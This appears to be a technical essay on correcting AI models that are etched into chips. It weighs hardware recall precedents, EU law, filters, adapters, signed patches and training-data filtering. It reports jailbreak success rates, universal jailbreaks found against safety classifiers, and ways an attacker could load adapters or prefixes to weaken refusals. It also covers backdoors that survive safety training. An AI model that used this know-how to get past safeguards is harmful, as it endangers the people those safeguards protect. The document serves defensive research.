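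Intel's testers noticed the problem in May 1994. It affected about one division in nine billion, so Intel considered it trivial and corrected the design without telling customers. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found that three Pentium computers gave the wrong answer to 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while his older computers got it right. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. CNN reported the story on 22 November, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. About a week later, Intel agreed to replace any faulty chip. Intel's 1994 annual report records a charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the processors.

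Few owners took up the offer. In *Computers*, a Wall Street Journal article, Hill (1995) put the number of faulty machines at about 5.5 million and said owners were returning less than 10 per cent of the chips. Consumers returned between 1 and 3 per cent. Companies returned about a quarter, partly because they had support staff and service firms would replace the chips on site for some of them. About 1.5 million unsold faulty chips accounted for roughly half of Intel's charge.

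The second case is a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. A boot ROM is the read-only memory that holds the first code a processor runs when it starts. Researchers disclosed the flaw on 24 April 2018. It let anyone with physical access to a console run software that Nintendo had not approved. According to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw affects some Tegra processors released before 2016, so it was older than the console.

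NDTV's *Nintendo Switch sales hit 17.79 million units since launch* reported that Nintendo had sold 17.79 million Switches by the end of March 2018. Nintendo sold 15.05 million of those in the last twelve months, which shows how quickly a popular product can spread a fault before anybody reports it. Katherine Temkin, one of the researchers, explained in SiliconANGLE's *'Unpatchable' Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) that the factory could make small corrections to the boot ROM, but nobody could make them afterwards.

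Corrected consoles were reaching customers by July, less than three months after the disclosure, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). Nintendo's lawyer later told a court that the company had also released a new version of its hardware in response to a hacking group's tool. He described "countless hours of engineering" and changes to manufacturing and distribution around the world, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo says it released new Switch hardware to combat hacking*, but gave no figure for the cost.

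Other companies, including Cisco, also used the Tegra X1. Cisco (2018) released software updates for its affected products that left the faulty code in the chip but permanently closed the usual route to it. For a hardwired model, the equivalent would be a better filter on the host.

The third flaw affected far more devices. On 27 September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a way of exploiting the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips. Trend Micro's *Permanent Jailbreak on iPhones Possible Using Checkm8 Unpatchable Exploit* counts eleven generations of iPhones with those chips, and MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) puts the number of devices in the hundreds of millions. On phones, "jailbreak" means removing the maker's restrictions from the device.

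Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle security flaws, concluded that replacing the device was the only certain remedy. They also noted that the attack needs physical access, that its effects disappear when the phone restarts, and that it does not unlock information protected by the owner's PIN or fingerprint.

Apple did not recall the devices. Its newer A12 and A13 chips did not have the flaw, but two affected products were still on sale when it became public, according to iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained*. Apple published its entry in the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-8900* (2025), more than five years after the disclosure.

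### How far the comparison holds

In all three cases, new production could be correct while the old devices kept their flaw for as long as they lasted. Some people preferred the faulty version. PC Perspective's *Thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy Nintendo Switch* (July 2018) suggested that readers who wanted to install their own software look for a used console. On the resale site Swappa, the *Nintendo Switch* listings include an "unpatched" console that its seller promotes as "mod-friendly" and another unpatched console running version 21.1.0 of the system software. Consoles were running versions 4 and 5 when the flaw became public, so years of updates have not removed it.

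Some buyers could also want a chip with a well-known jailbreak. Few Pentium owners returned their faulty chips, though hardly any of them wanted wrong answers. Someone who bought a hardwired chip to write scam letters would have a reason to keep the version that complied.

The comparison is weaker on the question of what counts as a fault. A division has one correct answer, and a 1985 technical standard sets how accurately a computer should calculate it, so Nicely could prove that his Pentium was wrong. Even so, people disagreed about how much the error mattered. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years, while IBM said that spreadsheet users might encounter it as often as every 24 days.

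A language model has no comparable specification. A developer can publish rules for how its model should behave, but people still have to judge whether an answer breaks them. OpenAI had no test for GPT-4o's sycophancy, and Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how urgent the jailbreak of Fable 5 was. The maker of a hardwired chip could deny that the model was faulty, and customers would have no calculation like Nicely's division to show that it was.

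A correction would also achieve less than it did for the Pentium. The faulty chip made the same mistake every time it divided the same two numbers, and filling in the table removed the bug. A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because the computer usually picks tokens partly at random. Attackers can also reword it in thousands of ways. Retraining would make the known versions succeed less often, but it would leave undiscovered ones and could make the model worse at something else. The replacement chip would almost certainly have jailbreaks too, since the AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

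An attacker also had to have the Switch or the iPhone in hand, one device at a time, whereas anyone who can send text to a hardwired chip, including over a network, can try a jailbreak. That makes the risk greater than in the two boot-ROM cases. But the possible damage is smaller, because the boot-ROM flaws let an attacker take over a device's software, while a jailbroken copy of an old 8-billion-weight model can only produce what that model is capable of writing.

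### How long would a replacement take?

The two months that Taalas claims for a re-spin cover only part of the process. Somebody has to find the fault, retrain the model and test it before that period begins, and afterwards the new chips have to reach customers. The timetable below illustrates how long the whole process might take, and every figure except the two months is invented.

| Step | Months |
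|---|---|
| Confirm the fault and find its cause | 0.5 |
| Retrain the model and test it | 1.5 |
| Turn the new weights into working cards (Taalas's claim) | 2 |
| Check the cards and ship them | 1 |
| Total before the first swap | 5 |

If the two months end when the design goes to the factory, manufacturing time adds to the total. Three months for manufacturing, also an invented figure, would bring it to eight months.

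Suppose there are 100,000 chips in use, with 36 months of life left when somebody discovers the fault, and that owners who decide to swap do so evenly over the two months after the new chips arrive. These numbers are also invented. One way to measure the exposure is in chip-months, where one faulty chip in use for one month counts as one:

exposure = N × [ s × (T + W/2) + (1 − s) × L ]

N is the number of chips, s the share that owners swap, T the months until replacements arrive, W the months the swaps take, and L the months the other chips stay in use. With T at five months, chips that owners swap stay in use for an average of six months after the discovery. Chips that owners keep stay in use for 36 months. The Pentium return rates that Hill reported give two realistic values for s.

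| Share of chips swapped | Exposure if replacements take 5 months | Exposure if they take 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| 25 per cent, as with companies' Pentiums | 2,850,000 | 2,925,000 |
| 3 per cent, the highest estimate for consumers' Pentiums | 3,510,000 | 3,519,000 |
| None | 3,600,000 | 3,600,000 |

Faster manufacturing greatly reduces exposure if every chip gets replaced. At consumer return rates, a three-month delay adds less than 1 per cent to the exposure, because nearly all the exposure comes from chips that nobody replaces. Taalas's claimed two-month manufacturing time therefore matters most to a company that runs its own chips.

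A filter update would do much better than any of these. If it reached all 100,000 hosts after three weeks, the longest Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 could have taken, the exposure would be about 70,000 chip-months. This assumes that a filter can stop the fault and that the maker can reach the hosts. A company that ran the chips itself could also switch them off at once, but it would lose the service.

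The calculation leaves out the time before anyone notices the fault, which was at least several months for the Pentium. It also treats all chips as equally dangerous, although a few held by people who would misuse them could do more harm than all the others combined.

Replacement costs may be manageable for small models. Li projects a unit cost of $165 for a chip with a seven-billion-weight model at volumes above 100,000, so replacing the whole illustrative fleet would cost about $16.5 million before shipping and labour. At 10,000 chips, the projected cost rises to as much as $377 each because the one-off design costs are spread over fewer chips. A maker that expected few owners to respond would therefore pay more for each replacement. It would also have to scrap unsold chips with the old weights, as Intel did with its stock. Each re-spin of Liu and colleagues' far larger design would cost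 tens of millions of dollars.

The expense of replacing chips could recur often, because someone could easily find a jailbreak in the new model before the first round of replacements had all arrived. Replacement therefore suits a rare, serious fault, such as a planted backdoor, better than a steady stream of new jailbreaks.

### Who can make an owner swap?

When the developer runs the chips in its own data centre, it decides what to do about a faulty chip and pays for it. A government can also put pressure on the developer, as the United States did with the order that took Fable 5 offline.

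A developer that sells chips to another organisation depends on the contract to recover faulty ones. It could lease the chips instead, or make future supplies conditional on the return of old ones. Neither would help much against a buyer willing to break the agreement, particularly a foreign state. If the fault were a jailbreak that made the model help with military work, the state might see it as an advantage.

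Large customers can also put pressure on the manufacturer. Intel resisted weeks of bad publicity until IBM's decision to stop shipments made its position untenable. A server company that built hardwired chips into its products could have similar influence over their maker. That would secure an offer of replacements, but it would not ensure that the replacements were used.

Makers of consumer devices have very little control over whether owners replace faulty hardware. A console company can try to detect modified machines and block them from its online services, as SiliconANGLE suggested Nintendo might do, but this only affects owners who want those services. A hardwired model in a pair of glasses or a laptop cartridge may never need a connection, so its maker would have no online service to withhold.

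### What EU law requires

Two EU laws are directly relevant to faulty models in hardware. The first, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847), covers "products with digital elements", which broadly means hardware and software whose foreseeable use involves a connection to a device or network. This includes components that companies sell separately, so a hardwired chip on a server card or in a laptop cartridge would almost certainly be covered. The Act excludes medical devices and motor vehicles that have their own EU rules, so a hearing aid, blood pressure monitor or car with a hardwired model would normally come under those rules instead.

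The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and must usually provide security updates free of charge. Where the requirement applies, their products must also allow security updates to fix vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must correct, withdraw or recall products that do not comply. These duties do not cover products sold before that date unless someone substantially modifies them. A separate duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting began on 11 September 2026 and covers older products too.

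It is unsettled how the Act would apply to weights in mask ROM. A manufacturer could argue that updating the filters on the host is enough, or that the update requirement can't apply to fixed circuitry. That argument would be weak for a device whose filters nobody can update either.

It is also unclear which faults in a model count as vulnerabilities. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition fits a flaw that lets a prompt hijack an agent and give an attacker control of a computer. It fits sycophancy poorly because no attacker is involved. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon falls somewhere in between.

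The second law, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), deals with the model itself. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

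The provider of HC1's model is probably Meta, not Taalas. Meta could stop distributing the weights if the Commission asked, but it cannot retrieve Taalas's chips. A developer that ordered chips for its own private model, however, would be the model's provider and would probably know who had bought the chips.

If a device sold as an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, national authorities can give the company that sells it at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. Even by Taalas's own figures, making a new chip takes about three times as long, so the company would have to update the surrounding software, disable the device or take it back.

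The AI Act defines the recall of a system as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A company can disable an online service remotely, but it needs the owner's cooperation to recall a chip in a device with no connection. EU consumer law helps a little. Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has required companies that recall dangerous consumer products to offer a free remedy, such as a replacement or a refund. Intel also offered free replacements, but at most 3 per cent of consumers asked for one.

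## Can a frozen model be corrected without replacing the chip?

If most owners keep their faulty chips, a correction has to reach the chips already in use. An operator can filter the model's inputs and outputs, load an adapter that changes its behaviour, or rewrite some of the weights if the designer left them rewritable. Experiments on ordinary hardware show that filters and adapters can correct a good deal. But whoever can apply a correction can usually remove it too, and the memory that stores it can also store malicious changes.

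### Outside filters

Filters could guard a hardwired chip because they don't change the main model's weights. An input classifier checks the prompt before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer.

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model trained only to be helpful writes sample questions and answers for each item. The developers translate and reword these samples, apply known jailbreak techniques to them, and train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they extend the list and repeat the process.

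The output classifier gives a new score after every token, estimating whether the finished answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in automated tests, 86 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4 per cent against the guarded one. The classifiers needed 23.7 per cent more computing and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. Sharma and colleagues had offered 405 people up to $15,000 to break a stricter prototype. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. Anthropic's later summary says that participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

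Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that the output classifier could not interpret without seeing the question. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore reads the question and answer together. To save computing, it starts with a probe, which is a weighted sum of the main model's own internal signals:

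score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the signals in the model's layers for the current token, and training sets the constants w and b. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd token does not stop an answer. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the signals. About 5.5 per cent of traffic scores high enough to go to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final decision combines both scores, which works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

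| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

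The saving in computing is clear, but the gain in security is less certain, because with a count of one in 198,000 attempts the true rate could still be higher than the one in the first row. Results also depend on who does the testing. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that an automated attack got at least 92 per cent of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on three Claude models, while the models lost less than 5 per cent of their ability.

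Filters and other safeguards also differ greatly between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the AI Security Institute had already developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI may have improved the safeguards between the two tests, or the institute's experts may have been better at finding jailbreaks.

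#### Filters on a hardwired chip

To keep up with the chip at Taalas's claimed speed, a separate classifier on a GPU would have to read 17,000 tokens per second for each user. The two-stage arrangement would reduce this load by sending the classifier only about a twentieth of the traffic.

The probe needs the model's internal signals. In Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture, the host handles signals at every layer and could compute a probe. On HC1, Taalas would have to build the probe into the chip, and it has not described any such circuit. A probe that reads all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would take up little room, since its 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights need only as much memory as two tokens of conversation.

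The developer could store the probe's weights in rewritable memory and update them as attacks change. This would be safer than an adapter slot, because a probe reads the model's signals without altering them. Someone who tampered with the probe could switch off the filter or block harmless answers, but could not retrain the model.

#### Who keeps the filter on

A developer that runs the chips itself can update a filter, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, and watch the traffic for new attacks.

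If the developer sells the chips to an organisation or state, it can supply a filter and regular updates, but only a contract obliges the buyer to use them. Some buyers would have good reasons to object. A filter against biological weapons may block questions from a government's own virologists, and a government may not want a foreign company to log its staff's conversations. Without logs, the developer would have to learn about jailbreaks from other customers. Those reports would still help, because chips with the same weights are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

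Consumer devices have less computing power to spare. A pair of glasses probably could not run a classifier the size of Haiku, so its maker would have to use a very small guard or a probe. Most owners would probably leave the filter on, even on a device like Li's cartridge where they could remove it, so it would protect them and their families from harmful answers they did not want.

Filters work best on harm that is visible in the text. They are less useful against a habit such as GPT-4o's flattery, which was spread across many conversations that each looked harmless.

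### Adapters as patches

An adapter changes the model's own behavior, so it can correct patterns that a filter would miss. The strongest evidence concerns refusals. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained adapters for several models, including the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model family in HC1. Their training data was about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, and they compared the adapters with fine-tuning all the weights on the same data.

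| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | With an adapter | After fine-tuning all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak test | 18.3% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| Successful attacks, SaladBench test | 24.6% | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.5% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Mathematics | 45.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |

Fine-tuning all the weights on safety data alone stopped slightly more attacks than the adapter did, but it badly damaged the model, which often refused harmless requests. The adapter did much less damage. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the direction of its changes, which lie mostly outside the patterns that the original weights use. Leaving the original weights frozen may therefore be an advantage for this type of repair. Results varied between models. On Mistral 7B, the adapter cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 56.7 to 7.15 per cent, and the general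 knowledge score fell from 56.8 to 53.4 per cent.

A developer would need to keep issuing patches as users found new jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues simulated this by splitting 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and training on one more group in each round. On Llama, the WildJailbreak success rate fell to 10.8, then 5.75, then 1.5 per cent. General knowledge hardly changed, and the score for conversation quality fell from 7.43 to 7.16 out of 10. The test prompts were fixed, so the experiment does not show how the patched model would fare against someone who studied the patch to find a way round it.

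#### How small a patch can be

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that rank-1 adapters gave the best balance between safety and reasoning ability, and that changing the middle layers worked better than changing the early or late ones. Its theoretical analysis suggests that using a higher rank than the task needs damages the model's other abilities.

A patch may not need an adapter slot. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) placed a learned prefix in front of every prompt. The prefix is 50 artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same format as ordinary tokens but need not match any word. For Llama 2 7B, the prefix has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, or 0.003 per cent of the model's size. A typical adapter is about 200 times larger.

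Arif and colleagues trained the prefix in two steps. They first trained it to make the faulty model imitate a safer model's answers, then trained it on pairs of answers, one from each model, to favour the safer model's. This required the safer model's answers but not its weights. The prefixes substantially reduced toxic language and brought the model's gender bias close to that of the safer model.

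On a hardwired chip, a prefix would take up as much room as 50 tokens of conversation. The host would have to send lists of numbers to the chip instead of words. In Li's design, the host already converts text into those lists, so a prefix should work there. Taalas has not said what form of input HC1 takes. If a chip accepts such lists, an attacker could presumably also send it a prefix trained to weaken refusals.

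#### What a patch can and cannot correct

Toxicity and gender bias are dispositions, so the prefix results suggest that small patches can correct some unwanted habits. Returning to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is harder. If W is the frozen matrix and V is the same matrix in the earlier version, an adapter would have to supply the difference:

BA = V − W

An adapter of rank r can exactly convert the chip's fixed weight matrix W into the earlier model's matrix V only if V − W has rank r or less. Fine-tuning all the weights usually produces a difference of much higher rank, so the adapter could only approximate the earlier model, though it might still remove the fault.

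Adapters seem less promising against planted backdoors. Hubinger's group could not reliably remove such backdoors with ordinary safety training, and adapter training is a more restricted form of it.

Knowledge is the hardest part of a frozen model to correct. An adapter could be trained to stop the model from using what it knows about a hazardous subject, but the knowledge would remain in the ROM, and anyone who removed the adapter would recover it without fine-tuning. The adapter might still work against users who can only send prompts, as unlearning mostly did in Che and colleagues' tests. Nobody has tested this on a hardwired chip.

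An adapter slot lets an attacker change the model by the same means as the developer. Limiting the adapter's size cannot block attacks while allowing repairs, because a rank-1 adapter can be enough for either. The chip therefore needs a way to verify who made the adapter.

### Signed adapters

A digital signature can provide this. The developer has two matching keys, which are long numbers. The private key, which the developer keeps secret, creates signatures. The public key can only check them. A chip with signed adapters would work roughly as follows.

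1. The developer packs the adapter together with the name of the chip it is for and a version number, v. It computes a fingerprint of the package, a short number that changes if anybody alters a single bit, and signs the fingerprint with the private key.
2. The factory builds the public key into the chip's mask ROM, where nobody can replace it.
3. At start-up, the host copies the package into the chip's SRAM. The chip blocks further writing to that memory, computes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If the host could still write after the check, it could submit a genuine adapter and then swap it for another.
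4. The chip compares v with a counter, c, in memory that keeps its contents without power and can only count upwards, such as a row of tiny fuses. If v is lower than c, the chip rejects the package. If v is higher, the chip raises c to match.
5. The chip generates text only while the slot holds an adapter that has passed these checks. Otherwise the owner could leave the slot empty and run the faulty original.

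The whole rule is short: run only if the signature is valid and v ≥ c.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes similar steps for digital licences, which would let an AI chip do a set amount of computing before it needs a new licence. Each new licence has a higher number, so owners cannot reuse old ones, and each chip has a permanent identity number, so they cannot share one licence among several chips. With a patch, however, the chip has to accept the same version again every time it starts.

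#### Forcing an update

The five steps keep out forged and outdated adapters, but they do not make anybody install a new one. A chip running version 6 cannot detect that version 7 exists if its owner never loads it.

An expiring licence would get owners to install patches. The developer could sign a licence for, say, a billion tokens, and issue the next one only for use with the latest patch. Without a new licence, the chip would then stop or slow down. A token limit would be easier to enforce than a date, because the owner controls the host computer's clock. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes something close to this for data-centre AI chips in general. A security module would block any chip that lacked up-to-date firmware (the basic software that runs a device) or, where required, a current licence. When somebody found a vulnerability, users would have to install the fix.

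The circuits for checking licences would be small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a proposal for security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, with the public key in mask ROM. Spreading 10,000 such blocks across a chip would take at most 400 million transistors, less than 1 per cent of HC1's 53 billion.

Protecting those circuits from the chip's owner is harder. An owner with a good laboratory might reset the counter or alter the circuit that stops the chip. CNAS notes that makers of existing commercial security features did not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them strong enough. Ansari judges that on-chip metering, which an expiring licence requires, still needs research.

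A signature also shows who approved a patch, not whether the patch is good. OpenAI would presumably have signed the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The rising counter would then have prevented operators from restoring the previous version until OpenAI signed it again under a higher number.

### Who should hold the key?

If the developer runs the chips itself, it can hold the key. If it sells them, who holds the key becomes a political question, because the holder can change how the buyer's model behaves and, with expiring licences, can also switch the model off.

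An expiring licence would make the country in Falk's example dependent on a foreign supplier again, which it bought its chips to avoid. The country might accept a chip that needs the developer's signature for any change but keeps running without one. It might also insist that changes need its own signature, so that neither side could alter the model alone. Either arrangement would let the country decline a repair. The developer cannot have the power to force a repair if the country must be certain that nobody abroad can stop its chips.

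A third party could hold the key, or several parties could each hold part of it. O'Gara and colleagues list issuing licences jointly as a subject for further research. They also mention the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. It was never widely used because of objections about privacy and technical weaknesses.

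Ansari suggests that hardware need only show clearly when someone has tampered with it, not prevent all tampering, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on verification in nuclear agreements. For hardwired chips, inspectors could then check the hardware and the version of the patch. This would require states to admit inspectors, and consumer devices would never be inspected.

#### If the key leaks or its holder disappears

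A thief with the private key could sign harmful adapters for every chip that holds the matching public key. The developer could not replace that public key, because it would be as permanent as the weights. The thief could also sign a package with the highest possible version number, and any chip that loaded it would then reject all genuine patches.

A manufacturer could limit the damage from a stolen private key by building in several public keys, each with a fuse that disables it, and storing the private keys in separate places. The chips would still need to receive the order to disable the stolen key. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a body with central control over AI chips would attract attackers even if it never abused that control.

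If the key's holder went out of business, chips with an expiring licence would stop working, perhaps while a hospital was using them. Other chips would stay on their last patch indefinitely. A developer could deposit a copy of the key with a trustee, but that copy could also be stolen.

### What processor microcode shows

Ordinary processors already work much like this. Many of their instructions run as short internal programs called microcode, which the factory stores in read-only memory on the chip. Since the mid-1990s, processors have also had a small rewritable memory, which manufacturers use to correct chips that customers already own. Intel's Pentium Pro, released about a year after the company agreed to replace its faulty Pentiums, could take microcode patches. A patch disappears when the power goes off, so the computer loads it again at each start, and the processor checks the maker's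 signature before using it.

The signature check can itself be faulty. In September 2024, security researchers at Google told AMD that several generations of its processors checked microcode signatures too weakly, so someone with administrator control of a computer could load microcode that AMD had never approved. AMD sent its customers a fix in December, and the researchers made the flaw public in February 2025.

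An intruder would have needed administrator control to exploit the flaw in AMD's check. The owner of a hardwired chip has that control from the start, so a similar flaw would be more serious on a chip meant to restrict its owner. AMD corrected its check by sending out an update. On a hardwired chip, a flaw in a check made entirely of fixed circuits would be as permanent as a flaw in the weights, while a rewritable check would need protection of its own.

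Owners also usually have a reason to install a microcode patch, because it makes their computer more reliable or secure, but a patch that only makes a model refuse more often may offer them nothing. Even AMD's flaw was useful, because the Google researchers later published tools for writing custom microcode on processors without the repair.

### Leaving part of the model rewritable

A designer could leave some of the original weights rewritable instead of using an adapter to add a small correction to frozen weights. Li proposes a hybrid that hardwires the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold 60 to 70 per cent of the weights. The other 30 to 40 per cent, which prepare the queries, keys and values for attention, would sit in on-chip SRAM. Li expects this chip to keep 70 to 80 per cent of the energy advantage of the fully hardwired design, but has not built or simulated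 it.

The hybrid would also be much larger. Li estimates that a bit takes 0.12 square micrometres in ROM and 0.3 in SRAM. Storing seven billion four-bit weights entirely in ROM would therefore take 3,360 square millimetres. Moving 30 to 40 per cent of them into SRAM would raise this to between about 4,900 and 5,400, not counting wiring.

A developer could retrain every attention weight on this chip, and so could correct much more than on a chip with an adapter slot. Removing knowledge might still be difficult. In 2022, Kevin Meng and others found that feed-forward layers play a large part in recalling facts, and those layers would be frozen. The developer could train the attention weights to make the knowledge harder to reach, but anybody who restored the old weights would undo the change.

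Li proposes no check on who may load the attention weights, so an attacker could fine-tune them on a downloaded copy of the model and load the result, as with an adapter. The table compares the options for a model of seven or eight billion weights.

| What can be rewritten | Numbers that can change | What the developer can correct | What an attacker with the same access can do |
|---|---|---|---|
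| Probe on the chip | 131,072 | Which answers the chip blocks | Switch off the filter |
| Learned prefix | 204,800 | Refusals and some habits | Probably weaken refusals |
| Rank-16 adapter, query and value matrices | 6.8 million | Refusals and many habits | Remove refusals and teach a narrow subject |
| All attention weights | 2.1 to 2.8 billion | Most behaviour, and possibly access to some knowledge | Remove refusals and probably teach much more |

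Any memory large enough to correct a frozen model thoroughly also leaves enough room to tamper with it thoroughly. The chip only stores and multiplies numbers, so its circuits can't distinguish a weight that makes the model refuse a request from one that makes it comply.

Repairing refusals takes only a small amount of memory, and any extra mostly lets the model learn new material. That helps a developer keep the model's knowledge up to date, but it also helps an attacker teach the model a subject that the developer kept out of the training data. A manufacturer that only wants to repair refusals and habits could therefore provide a small slot that accepts only signed adapters, and leave the rest of the model frozen.

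## What should be established about a model before it is frozen?

An adapter cannot remove knowledge from the ROM, and some owners will never install one, so most of the work of making a hardwired model safe has to happen before the factory makes the masks. Falk argues in *AI baked into silicon* that developers need to test a model thoroughly before etching it into millions of chips, and warns that today's testing methods are far from comprehensive. Falk also suggests that manufacturers may not mind selling a model they can't update, because customers then have a reason to buy next year's device.

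### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when the developer trains it on an enormous collection of text. Data filtering removes text containing unwanted facts before pretraining, while unlearning tries to remove the facts afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on biology that might help somebody make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, slightly fewer than HC1's Llama has.

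The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built works in two stages. The first searches each document for terms typical of hazardous biology, using a list that another language model compiled. About 92 per cent of the documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and are kept. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the rest and decides which to remove. This step used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents.

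The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general ability, but much worse on hazardous biology. On one version of the biology test they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with protections added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the other protections but did not bring back any hazardous biology knowledge in the filtered models.

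The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very many steps. Somebody who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. Good data may be harder to get, since the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. The models were weaker than other open models of the same size, and the tests used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous ability.

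Filtering the training data and freezing the weights each make up for a weakness of the other. Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of the weights, and a chip with no adapter slot prevents anyone from training it back in, however many steps they run. Freezing does not stop jailbreaks, but a jailbreak can't extract facts that the model never learned. The combination protects only the chip, not public copies of the weights.

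#### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Neither measure stops a user from supplying the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on 1,000 biology questions that each came with a summary of a scientific paper containing the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, notes that a model can also gain dangerous abilities from tools such as online search. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, because the person could search without it. That seems right for looking up facts, but a capable model might also help someone understand and combine what they found.

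Adding circuit breaking to filtered models helped them resist answering the questions even when they were given the answer. This method, which Che's group tested under the name representation rerouting, trains a model to scramble its internal signals when it processes hazardous text. The only attack that beat every defence was to fine-tune the model and then supply the document. Nobody can fine-tune a model on a chip with no adapter slot, so a model with both filtering and circuit breaking looks like a good candidate for freezing, though it would be a poor assistant for a legitimate virologist. For models that a company hosts, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material in a separate database that only trusted users can open. A company that runs hardwired chips could do the same.

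#### Filtering individual tokens

A later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi, who works at Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and they replaced these with a blank marker that the models did not learn to predict.

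The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. For whole-document filtering, the fraction was one thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU did. The token-filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which matters for a chip because the developer has to finish refusal training before manufacture.

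#### What filtering leaves out

Filtering training data works better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on text with abusive material removed were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a few documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

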